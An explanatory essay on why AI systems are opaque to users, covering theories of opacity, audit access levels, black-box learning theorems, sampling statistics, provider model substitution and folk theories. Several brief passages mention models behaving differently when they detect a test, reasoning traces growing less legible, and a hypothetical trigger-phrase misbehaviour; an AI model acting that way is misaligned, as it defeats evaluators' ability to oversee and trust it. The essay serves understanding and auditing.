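# Black-box AI and its users: what people can understand and exploit in systems they cannot inspect

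## What does it mean for an AI system to be a black box to its user?

A black box is a system that someone knows only through its inputs and outputs. Most people encounter AI this way. They type a question and read an answer, or a company runs their details through a program and tells them the result, but they don't see how the system produced it. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers have written a good deal about this "black box problem", though they often use the name for different things. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that the literature on AI has no agreed definition of opacity, the usual term for what makes a system a black box.

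Suppose a man with a swollen knee asks a chatbot whether he should see a doctor. He sees his question, the answer, and whatever else the company puts on the screen, such as a menu of models, some settings, or a summary of the text the model produced before answering. Together these make up the interface. He can reword the question, ask it ten times, or ask the chatbot for its reasons. He cannot see the company's standing instructions to the chatbot, any filters between him and the model, the texts the model learned from, or the computation that produced the answer.

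A woman applies for a loan, and her bank uses a scoring model to reject her. She knows what she wrote on the form and that she was refused. She may not know which other records the bank fed into the model, and she does not know how the model weighed them or where the bank set the cut-off. The man can change one word in his question and see how the reply changes, but she cannot resubmit the same form with a higher salary to find out whether salary was the problem.

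### What is inside the box

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a kind of neural network, which does a great deal of simple arithmetic. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* uses the perceptron, an early neural network, as an illustration. A perceptron is small enough to work through by hand. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs one if the sum passes a threshold and zero if it does not. A lender's perceptron might have a threshold of 1 and take three yes-or-no inputs: a steady job (weight 2), five years at the same address (weight 1) and a missed payment in the past year (weight −3). Someone with the job, the address and the missed payment scores 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, and the lender refuses the loan. Without the missed payment, the score is 3 and the lender approves it.

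The weights are the same for every applicant. During training, a program compares the network's outputs with examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs match the examples well enough. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular case, such as the sum of 0 for the applicant above, and they vary from applicant to applicant. A larger network has many layers, and the activations of each layer become the inputs of the next.

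A language model does this with text. It takes in words or pieces of words (tokens), computes a score for every token that could come next, and turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Anybody can work out the lender's rule by reading its three weights, but nobody can work out a language model's rule by reading its billions of weights, even if every one is visible.

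The text that goes into the model is usually longer than the user's question, because companies add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about such things as tone, forbidden topics and tools. The user therefore doesn't know the full input, whereas the usual notion of a black box assumes that the input and output are both visible and only the inner workings are hidden. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the kinds of access that AI companies could give to outside testers. It points out that a tester who has the system prompt may be able to tell whether a model failed to answer a dangerous question because it lacked the ability or because an instruction prevented it. A user who can't see the system prompt has to guess why the model refused.

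Many models also produce a reasoning trace before they answer. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, a news report from March 2026, describes such traces as the intermediate steps a model produces while solving a problem. Users may see the trace in full, in summary or not at all. The trace is itself part of the model's output, and it may not accurately describe the computation behind the answer.

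Reasoning traces may also be getting less detailed. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that improved the performance of OpenAI's Astra model but would make it reveal less of its "thinking". In November 2026, Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI researchers had since compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that newer ones increasingly solve hard tasks without writing out their steps in detail.

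### Opaque to whom, and when

Most writers on opacity start from a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who wrote it with computer simulations in mind, since these run through far more steps than a person could check. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque relative to an agent X at a time t if and only if X does not know, at t, some epistemically relevant element of the process. He calls a process *essentially* opaque to X, a stronger condition, if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know all the relevant elements.

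Opacity depends on both the person (X) and the time (t). A bank's scoring model is opaque to the applicant but may be clear to the analyst who built it. It could become clear to the applicant too if she obtained the formula and learned to read it, then become opaque again when the bank replaced the model. What counts as "relevant" also depends on the person. In Humphreys's example, one reader needs a particular step in a mathematical proof as part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to mention.

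The word "all", however, sets a very high bar. Even by the weaker definition, nearly every process, including central heating, is opaque to nearly everyone. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, observes that human minds are often opaque to one another in this sense, and that bureaucracies create the same problem for the governments that rely on them. A more workable test is whether a user lacks the facts about the system's workings that matter for their purpose. Greif gives grounds for this reading, since agents differ in their interests as well as their knowledge, and often no common standard settles what is relevant. The woman wants to know what she could change before she applies again. An official who checks the same model for discrimination wants to know how it treats groups of applicants, and could be well informed about that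 while knowing nothing about her case.

Humphreys defines essential opacity by the limits of the person, not the machine. In an earlier book, *Extending Ourselves*, he pointed to one such limit, that a computation may run too fast for humans to follow. Creel answers that speed cannot be the central limit. Even a trivial sum on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet a programmer can still understand it afterwards from the code and the logs.

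Slowing a large computation down would not help much either. Checking every step might take longer than a lifetime, and a person who finished might still not see how the steps combine to produce the result. Neural networks are her clearest example. Given the weights and an input image, a person could in principle trace the response of every artificial neuron and predict the network's label, but still be unable to say why the network got it right or how much each neuron contributed.

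### Where the opacity comes from

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three causes of opacity in systems such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring. A company or state may deliberately keep the workings secret. A person may lack the technical training to understand what they see. Or the opacity may come from machine learning itself and the scale at which it operates, in which case trained people also have trouble understanding the system.

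The causes call for different remedies. Secrecy was the cause in a recent American insurance dispute over nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of UnitedHealth used to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. According to Cofone, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026), managers set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's predictions, and a Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the system went live. According to the lawsuit against the company, about nine in ten appealed denials were reversed, but fewer than one patient in five hundred appealed. Understanding these figures requires no knowledge of the model's mathematics, but the company held them in its own records, where patients could not see them, and for years it fought to limit what it had to disclose about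 the tool. Courts can lift this kind of secrecy, and in March 2026 a federal court ordered the company to hand over policies, training materials, staff performance records and the workings of its internal AI review board. When people lack the training to understand such material, they need an expert to interpret it. When the cause is the system's scale, Cofone recommends disclosing whatever is still possible, because engineers who cannot explain an individual output can still describe the data, the error rates and the tests.

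Creel sets secrecy and lack of training aside and asks what a skilled person with full access could still fail to know. Her answer divides transparency by its object:

- *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs.
- *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- *Run* transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data.

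A person can understand one aspect of a computer system without understanding the others. Cosmologists ran the same model through two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their field had missed despite knowing the model well. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data, which nobody could discover by reading the program. The developers of a neural network know the training algorithm, because they chose it, and they know how the network computes, but they do not know, in any usable form, the rule it learned.

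This division helps identify what the woman needs to know, which a list of causes does not. Suppose her credit file records a missed payment that never happened. Even if the bank published its algorithm and code, and both were faultless, she would not learn about the error. She needs to know what data the system used when it ran on her case.

*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks an explanation and whether anyone could provide one. Opacity is *shallow* when the user isn't given an explanation that others could provide. For example, a bank tells a customer that the system has declined a credit card but does not say why, although it could find out. Opacity is standard, or "black box", when experts cannot explain the output either, as with most neural networks. Opacity is *deep* when no expert could remove it even with the best efforts. Müller's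 argument for deep opacity is based on data, not on the size of the network. He argues that nobody can know what a collection of personal records might reveal under methods not yet invented, or in combination with another collection, so nobody can honestly promise the people in it that they will stay anonymous.

Kroll (2018), by contrast, argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that the black box is largely an excuse. No system is wholly inscrutable, he holds, because somebody built it for a purpose and judged it fit for that purpose. People can therefore understand it through its design goals, or through its inputs, outputs and consequences, without following the mechanism. Kroll also considers complexity a choice, and notes that aircraft makers guarantee safety and performance even though their systems are complex. He imagines a credit model that has learned to rely on the quality of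 a borrower's clothes, which correlates with income but does not make anyone creditworthy. He argues that a responsible lender would catch this in testing and reject the model, and he calls it malpractice for a lender to deploy a model it cannot vouch for.

This argument seems right, or nearly right, for credit scoring. The task is narrow, the lender can compare its predictions with who actually repaid, and it could have used a simpler model. The argument is weaker for a general chatbot. People ask it about knees, contracts and poetry, and "fit for purpose" means little when the builder cannot list the purposes. Kroll also concedes that the mechanisms of learning systems are generally hard to understand. A company that chooses to build such a system is responsible for its opacity, but still does not know why the system gave a particular answer.

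### What more access would remove

People have different kinds of access to a model, and auditors have terms for them. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish *black-box* access (designing inputs and studying the outputs), *grey-box* access (some internal information, such as token probabilities), *white-box* access (everything in the model, including weights and activations) and *outside-the-box* access (training data, documents, source code, internal test results). For language models, the kinds of access people actually have fall into roughly the following order.

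| Position | What the person can reach | Opacity removed | Opacity left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Own questions, the answers, any reasoning on display | Ignorance of how the system behaves on the questions one tries | Secrecy about system prompt, filters, weights and data; lack of training; scale |
| Programming interface | Own system prompt, some settings, sometimes token probabilities | Some secrecy about instructions and settings | Secrecy about weights, data and the provider's filters; lack of training; scale |
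| Open weights | Every weight and activation; freedom to retrain the model | Secrecy about the network itself | Secrecy about training data and methods; lack of training; scale |
| Weights, training data and staff knowledge | Nearly everything the developer has | Most secrecy, and much of the lack of training, since colleagues can explain | Scale |

Users can learn useful things about an AI system even through a chat window. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access because it yields concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves, which a design document cannot provide. But the chat window hides the system's components. Casper and colleagues note that outsiders cannot study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system, so a user who meets a refusal cannot tell whether it came from the model or a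 filter.

A programming interface lets a developer's own software send text to the model. The developer writes the system prompt instead of guessing at someone else's. Some interfaces also return probabilities, so the developer can see whether the model gave an answer of "yes" a probability of 0.98 or 0.55. In a chat window, the two answers look the same. Many businesses have this kind of access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes its standard grey-box case as a firm that deploys another company's model and has the prompts and logs but not the weights or training data. So when a customer chats with a shop's assistant, the shop knows things about the assistant that the customer doesn't, and the company that trained the model knows things that the shop doesn't.

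Some developers publish their weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, record each activation and retrain it. This ends the secrecy about the network, but the difficulty Creel described remains, because someone can trace everything and still not know the rule. The weights also don't include a record of how the model was trained. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats black-, grey- and white-box access as cumulative, each including the one before. It treats outside-the-box access separately, since a person could read the training documents without having the weights, or have the weights without the documents. The last row of the table therefore combines two kinds of access. That row also covers the people who can see the most, yet Cofone reports that even the engineers who built these systems often cannot say exactly why a given input led to a given output.

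Professional testers have often had access much closer to the first row than to the last. Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that developers often restricted outside evaluators to querying the model and reading its outputs, sometimes including the reasoning trace. Two such groups also had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas a European code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

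The table does not include the woman who was refused a loan. Auditors with black-box access can choose inputs and observe the outputs, but she had only one input, which she partly chose, and one output. Her bank's model might be a formula that fits on a page, yet she can know less about it than the man knows about a far more complicated program.

### Understanding, control and the feeling of control

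More access might bring more understanding, but users often care more about getting the result they want. Writers on technology discuss this as agency, a word that covers both effective control and felt control. Effective control is the ability to bring about the result one intends, and it can be measured by looking at results. Felt control, or the sense of agency, is the sense of having caused a result, and researchers measure it by asking people or by indirect tests.

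Adenuga and Dodge (2023), in *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, make a similar distinction between actual and perceived agency, and warn that self-reports capture only perceived agency. They also think that no direct measure of actual agency exists for AI systems that explain themselves. This seems too pessimistic when the user has a definite goal. For example, if someone asks for a hundred-word summary, counting the words shows whether they got the length they wanted.

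However, a single good result is weak evidence of control. Adenuga and Dodge compare a person who wipes their mouth with a napkin to a person who wears the cartoonist Rube Goldberg's "self-operating napkin", a contraption in which lifting a soup spoon sets off a chain of events, involving a toucan and a skyrocket, that swings a napkin across the wearer's face. Both end up with a clean mouth, but only the person holding the napkin can choose its direction and decide when to stop. Effective control depends on the range of results a person could have produced if they had wanted something different.

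In everyday life, people often have some of understanding, effective control and felt control without the rest. Most drivers have control of their car and feel that they do, but couldn't explain how the engine works. An aircraft engineer travelling as a passenger understands the plane well but has no control over it. A hotel guest who turns down a slow thermostat may notice no change and decide that the dial is a dummy, even though the room cools over the next hour as they wanted. The guest has effective control without feeling it or understanding the system. When a lift's close-door button does nothing, people who press it still feel that they closed the doors, which were going to close anyway. Adenuga and Dodge cite such buttons, and those at pedestrian crossings, as everyday examples of illusory agency. They also mention a study in which social media users were more satisfied when they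 had controls, whether or not the controls worked.

An explanation can help people understand a system without necessarily giving them control over it. Adenuga and Dodge call explanation one of several possible first steps towards agency because it improves a person's forethought, so that they can choose a better action next time. That only helps if a better action is open to them. The woman may learn that she was refused the loan because of her short credit history, but even if that is true, it may be of no use to her this year. The man may get a clearer answer by telling the chatbot to keep it short and leave out the Latin, without knowing why that works. He may also add "think like a doctor" and wrongly believe that the advice has improved.

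## How much can be learned about a system from its inputs and outputs alone?

The man with the swollen knee could test whether "think like a doctor" improves the advice by asking the same question a few hundred times, half with the phrase and half without, and comparing the answers. He would learn more about how the chatbot behaves without seeing inside it. Engineers and mathematicians worked on the limits of this kind of study in the 1950s and proved some of their results.

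W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) to the black box. In his example, an engineer is given a sealed box with input and output terminals. He can do what he likes to the inputs, and has to work out what he can about the contents. Ashby thought this was an everyday problem. A child learning to open a door, for example, moves the handle and watches the latch without seeing the mechanism that connects them. The engineer's only evidence about the box is a record of what he did and what the box did, moment by moment. If two boxes would produce the same record whatever he did, he cannot tell them apart, even if one contains springs and weights and the other an electrical circuit.

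### Lamps, locks and teachers

Edward F. Moore proved several theorems about such boxes in *Gedanken-experiments on sequential machines*, also from 1956. His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine from one state to another by a fixed rule, and the experimenter sees an output. In *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, Fields (2012) clearly explains the most relevant theorem. For any machine and any finite experiment on it, other machines exist that behave differently but would have produced the same results in that experiment.

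If a lamp's only button turns it on at the first press, off at the second, and so on, two states are enough to explain its behavior. But a lamp that alternated for a thousand presses and then stuck would produce the same record up to the thousandth press. Moore's proof works in the same way, since any rule that fits the observations could be the whole rule of a small machine or part of the rule of a larger one. Experiments can therefore establish a minimum number of states for a machine, but not a maximum.

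The result changes if the machine is known to have at most *n* states. If two machines of that size behave differently, some sequence of at most 2*n* − 1 inputs will show the difference. With a limit of ten states, nineteen presses are enough to determine how the lamp behaves. The limit rules out a lamp that sticks after a thousand presses, which would need about a thousand states to keep count. Even then, the experimenter can't distinguish the machine from others that behave identically, such as a lamp that does the same job with more parts. The experimenter also needs a way to start again, such as a reset button or a supply of identical lamps. For a single machine with no reset, Moore assumed that every state could be reached from every other, since otherwise one wrong press might make some states permanently unreachable.

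Nineteen presses are enough because the lamp has only one button. With ten buttons there are 10<sup>19</sup> sequences of nineteen presses. An experimenter can often skip most of them, but not with a combination lock that takes six digits and then either opens or returns to the start. The lock needs just twelve states: the start, the open state, and ten more to record how many digits someone has entered (one to five) and whether they were all correct. Of the million possible codes, 999,999 get the same response, so a wrong try rules out only that code, and finding the right one takes about 500,000 tries on average. At ten seconds a try, going through all million takes about 116 days.

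If the lock clicked after every correct digit, sixty tries would be enough. It is hard to open because each output reveals so little, not because the mechanism is large. People who try to work out a secret scoring rule from refusals face a similar problem, though usually a milder one. A chatbot that misbehaved only when a prompt contained one particular phrase would be much like the lock, and a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably never discover the misbehavior.

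Dana Angluin showed in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987) what kind of help would make the task manageable. Her machines accept or reject sequences of symbols, and her learner may ask two kinds of question:

- A *membership query* asks what the machine does with a particular sequence.
- An *equivalence query* puts forward a complete guess about the machine. A teacher either confirms the guess or gives a counterexample, a sequence on which the guess is wrong.

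With both kinds of query, Angluin's algorithm finds the smallest machine with the right behaviour. It needs at most *n* complete guesses for a machine with *n* states, and the total work grows polynomially, not exponentially, in *n* and the length of the longest counterexample. If the learner first guessed that the lock never opens, the teacher would have to reply with a sequence that opens it.

Users of a commercial chatbot have no such teacher and can only ask the first kind of question. As a substitute, Angluin suggested drawing inputs at random and checking the guess against them. A guess that passes enough checks is probably right about most inputs of the kind drawn, though it may be wrong about rare ones, such as the code that opens the lock.

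For a language model, this weaker guarantee is the realistic one. A computer's finite memory limits the number of states it can have, but the limit is too large to be useful. Meta's Llama 3 models, for example, have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows about 10<sup>102</sup> different prompts of twenty tokens. Chatbots also usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next.

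### What a run of correct answers is worth

Suppose someone asks a system 300 questions, drawn at random from the kind they care about, and all the answers are correct. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>, which is about 4.9% if *p* is 1% and lower if *p* is higher. Because this chance is below 5%, statisticians would put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing three by the number of correct answers.

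Ten correct answers in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 26%. (Dividing three by the number of answers gives 30%, but this shortcut is rough for small numbers.) Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 answers without a mistake. A single mistake in 300 answers raises the upper limit from 1% to nearly 1.6%.

All of this assumes that future questions come from the same pool as the test questions, that the system stays the same, and that somebody can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The last condition is a problem for the man with the knee, who is asking because he doesn't know. To test whether "think like a doctor" helps, he would need a doctor to mark the answers. If the phrase raised the share of good answers from 80% to 90%, he would need about 200 answers with it and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the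 difference.

People who generalise from a test also tend to assume that similar questions get similar answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption with 544 prompts that most people would find easy. The prompts come in families of four, each built from one original question. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

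The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and a family of closely related variants, they averaged 85.8%. All five could solve every family at least once within a few tries, so they seem to have had the ability but not used it reliably.

Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. This still matters to a business that needs every step of a long job to be correct. But the exam's failure rates do not carry over to everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. Mistakes in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who only types text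 would probably run into fewer of these failures.

Test results may also fail to carry over to everyday use because some models behave differently when they detect a test. A tester could match everyday questions in topic and difficulty and still get answers that everyday users would not get.

### When the system changes

Three hundred correct answers in March are evidence about the system as it was in March. If the provider updates it in April, the same input may give a different output. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley uses the term *update opacity* for cases where even expert users cannot say why the current and previous versions of a model give different outputs for the same input.

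*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) extends the idea from the model to the whole system around it. For example, a bank could keep the same scoring model but change the cut-off so that an applicant refused in March would pass in April. People who work with a system learn when to trust it and where it is weak, but after an update their understanding may still fit the old version. Sometimes nobody has kept a usable record of the change. Sometimes a record exists, but users can't access it or it is too technical to help them. Even a doctor with access to an update's documentation might have no time to read it while treating an emergency.

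Ferrario and Hatherley think companies should keep updating their systems, because a medical model that never changes may gradually stop fitting the patients it serves. They propose telling users about a change only when it is large enough that it could affect how far users should rely on the system, because users would soon stop reading the announcements if every change were announced. This seems sensible, but it leaves users dependent on the provider to measure and report the change.

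Users notice some changes by themselves. In early August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the software and servers that ran the models. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into computer code. The third could make the software drop the most probable next token.

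The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages tended to go there too, so some people got many bad answers while others got none. If the fault had struck at random, someone who sent 50 requests would have had about a one-in-three chance of encountering it. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the model. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

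Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August, because it had trouble telling the early complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its own evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users noticed the change before the company did, but they could not tell what had changed or that there were three separate faults. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and users could not verify this claim from the answers.

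Even the engineers had trouble identifying the causes. The third fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

### Has the provider swapped the model?

Businesses often rent a published model, such as one of Meta's Llama models, from a company that runs it on its own servers. They send text to an address (an *endpoint*) and get text back, but they can't see which weights produced it. The host can save money by quantising the model (storing its weights at lower precision) or by serving a smaller model under the same name. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test that can detect such changes from the text alone. The test compares the endpoint's text with text generated from the original weights, which anyone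 can get.

The tester collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the endpoint, and the same number from the original model. For any two answers to the same prompt, the similarity is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The tester then calculates:

*(average similarity within the original's answers) + (average similarity within the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)*

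If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should resemble each other as much as answers from the same set do, and the result should be close to zero. Suppose each answer is one word, and the original model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the endpoint gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the original match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two answers from the endpoint match with probability 0.5, as do one answer from the original and one from the endpoint. The result is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

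With few samples, the two sets of answers will differ somewhat by chance. A tester can allow for this by shuffling the answers between the sets many times and recalculating the difference each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the endpoint isn't serving the original model.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) evaluates this test and several others as ways to detect dishonest providers. The detection rates below vary widely with what the provider has changed.

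| Change to the model | Evidence used | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised, or altered to put a hidden watermark in its text | 25 prompts, about 10 answers each | Median detection rate of 77.4% | Gao and colleagues |
| Replaced by a different model | 25 prompts, about 10 answers each, compared character by character | Detection rate of 100%, but about 75% for some pairs of Llama models | Gao and colleagues |
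| Quantised (smaller models) | 25 prompts | Detection rate below 20%, and usually near the 5% expected from false alarms | Cai and colleagues |
| Quantised | A program trained to recognise each version's style from 10,000 texts | About 50% accuracy, the same as guessing | Cai and colleagues |

The two papers disagree about quantised models. Gao and colleagues found that the test was good at detecting every kind of quantisation they tried except the mildest, and some of their models were small. So a business that rents a model should take a positive result more seriously than a negative one.

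Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed such changes. One of Perplexity's endpoints differed from the original Llama model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed.

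A positive result can come from a software error rather than cheating by the provider. It also does not necessarily mean that the provider's answers are worse, because on a set of programming problems the size of the difference in text was only moderately correlated with the difference in accuracy.

The models in that audit are now old, but substitution is still a concern. *Real Money, Fake Models* (March 2026) examined unofficial resellers, or "shadow APIs", and found that one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed statistically from the official versions' answers. It also warns that passing the test doesn't prove a provider is honest, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

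A dishonest provider could exploit this by recognising well-known test questions and sending only those to the genuine model, as Cai and colleagues describe. It could also mix genuine and substitute answers at random, which makes the difference harder to detect. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) evaluates a method for estimating the share of requests that go to a substitute in such a mixture.

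Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues found that models could often name their family and developer, but correctly answered questions about their size or quantisation less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling a model that it was Llama usually made it give the wrong name. Token probabilities provide stronger evidence than text, but some providers don't reveal them. Secure hardware might one day prove which model is running, though only if the provider agrees to install it.

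When a model's weights are secret, most users have no original copy to compare it with. They can still save a set of answers and compare later ones with them, which might show that the model has changed. They would then have to find out separately whether it had got better or worse.

### What outsiders can learn well

People can still learn a lot about a system's behaviour. Fields points out that Moore's theorem allows an experimenter to build a working model of a machine and use it to plan further experiments. The theorem only rules out treating that model as complete.

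Suppose a firm uses a language model to copy the totals from invoices with similar layouts. The firm checks 10,000 of them against its accounts and finds 30 errors, which puts the error rate between about 0.2% and 0.4% with 95% confidence. It can also see which kinds of invoice the model often gets wrong, such as those with handwritten corrections. If the firm reran 300 of the checked invoices every week, it would normally see about one error. An update that raised the error rate to 3% would produce about nine, and the firm would notice. It can learn all this without knowing how the model reads a number, because the task is narrow, comes up often and has answers that someone can check. The man asking about his knee can learn much less, because he will ask only once or twice and cannot check the answer.

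In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) is more pessimistic about what people can learn from failures. After a plane crash, investigators work backwards from the wreckage and the flight recorder to the cause. When a process that includes a language model fails, investigators may be able to show that the model's output contributed, but they often can't be sure which instructions or internal states led to that output. Schliesser concludes that opacity makes it harder to learn from errors.

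Moore's theorem supports this argument for a single failure, because a huge number of different mechanisms could have produced one bad answer. But a failure is also a counterexample in Angluin's sense, an input on which someone's picture of the system is wrong. An engineer who has the full prompt and the same version of the model can run the prompt a hundred times, remove one instruction, and run it a hundred times more. If the failures mostly disappear, the engineer has found a cause in the input, even though the mechanism inside the network is still unknown. A commenter on Schliesser's post similarly suggested that people who notice odd behaviour could explore it with related test questions.

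Schliesser also objects that language models have no equivalent of a flight recorder. Nobody has a readable log of everything a network computed on the way to an answer, but a company can record the prompt, settings, model version and output, which is enough for the engineer's experiment. Anthropic's engineers traced their three faults even though privacy rules limited which conversations they could read. They were lucky that the faults were in ordinary software around the network, where an engineer can find and correct the faulty code. Users usually lack the system prompt, and by the time they investigate, the provider may have replaced the model.

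Schliesser's own account of air safety suggests a way to act without a full explanation. He quotes one of his teachers, the philosopher and turbine failure specialist George E. Smith, who observed that investigators may have good reason to guard against a possible cause of a crash simply because they cannot rule it out. Likewise, if the model keeps misreading handwritten corrections, the firm could send invoices that contain them to a member of staff, whether or not anyone finds out why the model misreads them.

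## What do users believe about AI systems, and how well do they predict them?

Most people try a chatbot a few times, hear what friends and colleagues think, and form a working picture of what it does and how. Psychologists call this picture a mental model. Researchers call it a folk theory when lay people build it from experience and hearsay and share it. People use their folk theories of how a platform works to decide what to do on it (DeVito, 2021).

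A folk theory can be wrong about how a system works and still predict its behavior well. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”* describes a 1986 study of what people believed about their thermostats. Some held the "feedback theory", that a thermostat switches the heating on and off to maintain a temperature. Others held the "valve theory", that turning up the dial makes more heat flow, like opening a tap. The feedback theory is right about most homes, but people who hold either theory correctly expect a higher setting to make the room warmer. Believers in the valve theory go wrong only in particular situations, such as when they set the dial to 30 degrees to warm a cold room faster.

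### Facebook's hidden filter

Much of the research on folk theories of algorithms began with Facebook's news feed. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. Facebook's software chose which of their friends' posts to show them, but 25 of the 40 did not know this. They assumed that the feed showed every post, and that they missed some because they scrolled too fast or logged in too rarely.

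The researchers built a program, FeedVis, that showed each participant's feed next to a list of everything their friends had posted. Seven participants had taken missing posts to mean that certain friends never posted, and one had assumed that she and a friend were not close. They could not have discovered these mistakes from the feed alone, because a friend whose posts Facebook hides looks the same there as a friend who posts nothing.

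The 15 people who knew about the filter had mostly worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, and seven had reasoned that there were too many posts for Facebook not to filter them. All 15 had used at least one setting to adjust their feed, and the six people who had never done so were all unaware of the filter. Awareness did not vary noticeably with years on Facebook. The link between using settings and knowing about the filter fits Ashby and Moore's assumption that an experimenter learns about a black box by changing its inputs, though people who already suspect a filter may also be more likely to look for the settings.

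Two to six months later, 30 of the participants answered a follow-up email, and 21 said they had started trying to influence what they saw. Some liked more posts to keep a friend in their feed, and others became more selective about what they liked. Eslami and colleagues report that knowing about the algorithm made people feel more in control overall. They did not measure whether the likes had the intended effect, so the finding is evidence only that people felt more in control.

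In *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), Eslami and colleagues identify ten theories that users hold about how their social media feeds are filtered. People whose interface gave visible hints about how the filter worked could quickly develop theories, and they used them to make plans. People can also improve their theories by pooling what they know. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024), a study of fans who coordinate their activity to influence algorithms, concludes from earlier research that users' theories are often not entirely accurate, but that users can make them more reliable by testing and refining them.

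### What people believe about chatbots and cars

Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, analysed focus groups in which lay people discussed chatbots such as ChatGPT. The participants had theories about where a chatbot gets its knowledge, what its characteristics are, and what they could expect from it. They formed these theories by trying chatbots out, comparing them to familiar objects, and guessing at the meaning of terms such as "machine learning". The theories shaped how they dealt with chatbots.

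People can know AI terms without understanding the technology well. In *Uncovering Students' Mental Models of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ganguly, Garika and Johri (2026) collected 64 concept maps (diagrams of how ideas relate) from students on a technology ethics course. The students could name many tools and uses, but their maps contained little about how the technology works or when and why to use it.

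Programmers' mistaken beliefs are easier to identify, because they often concern what a particular tool can do. O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, catalogued such mistakes from earlier research and from their own and their colleagues' experience. Several studies had found that programmers thought chatbots looked up their answers in a database. Some users believe that giving a programming assistant more information always improves the result. In one anecdote, a chatbot told a user that a task would take several weeks, and the user came back weeks later to ask how it was going.

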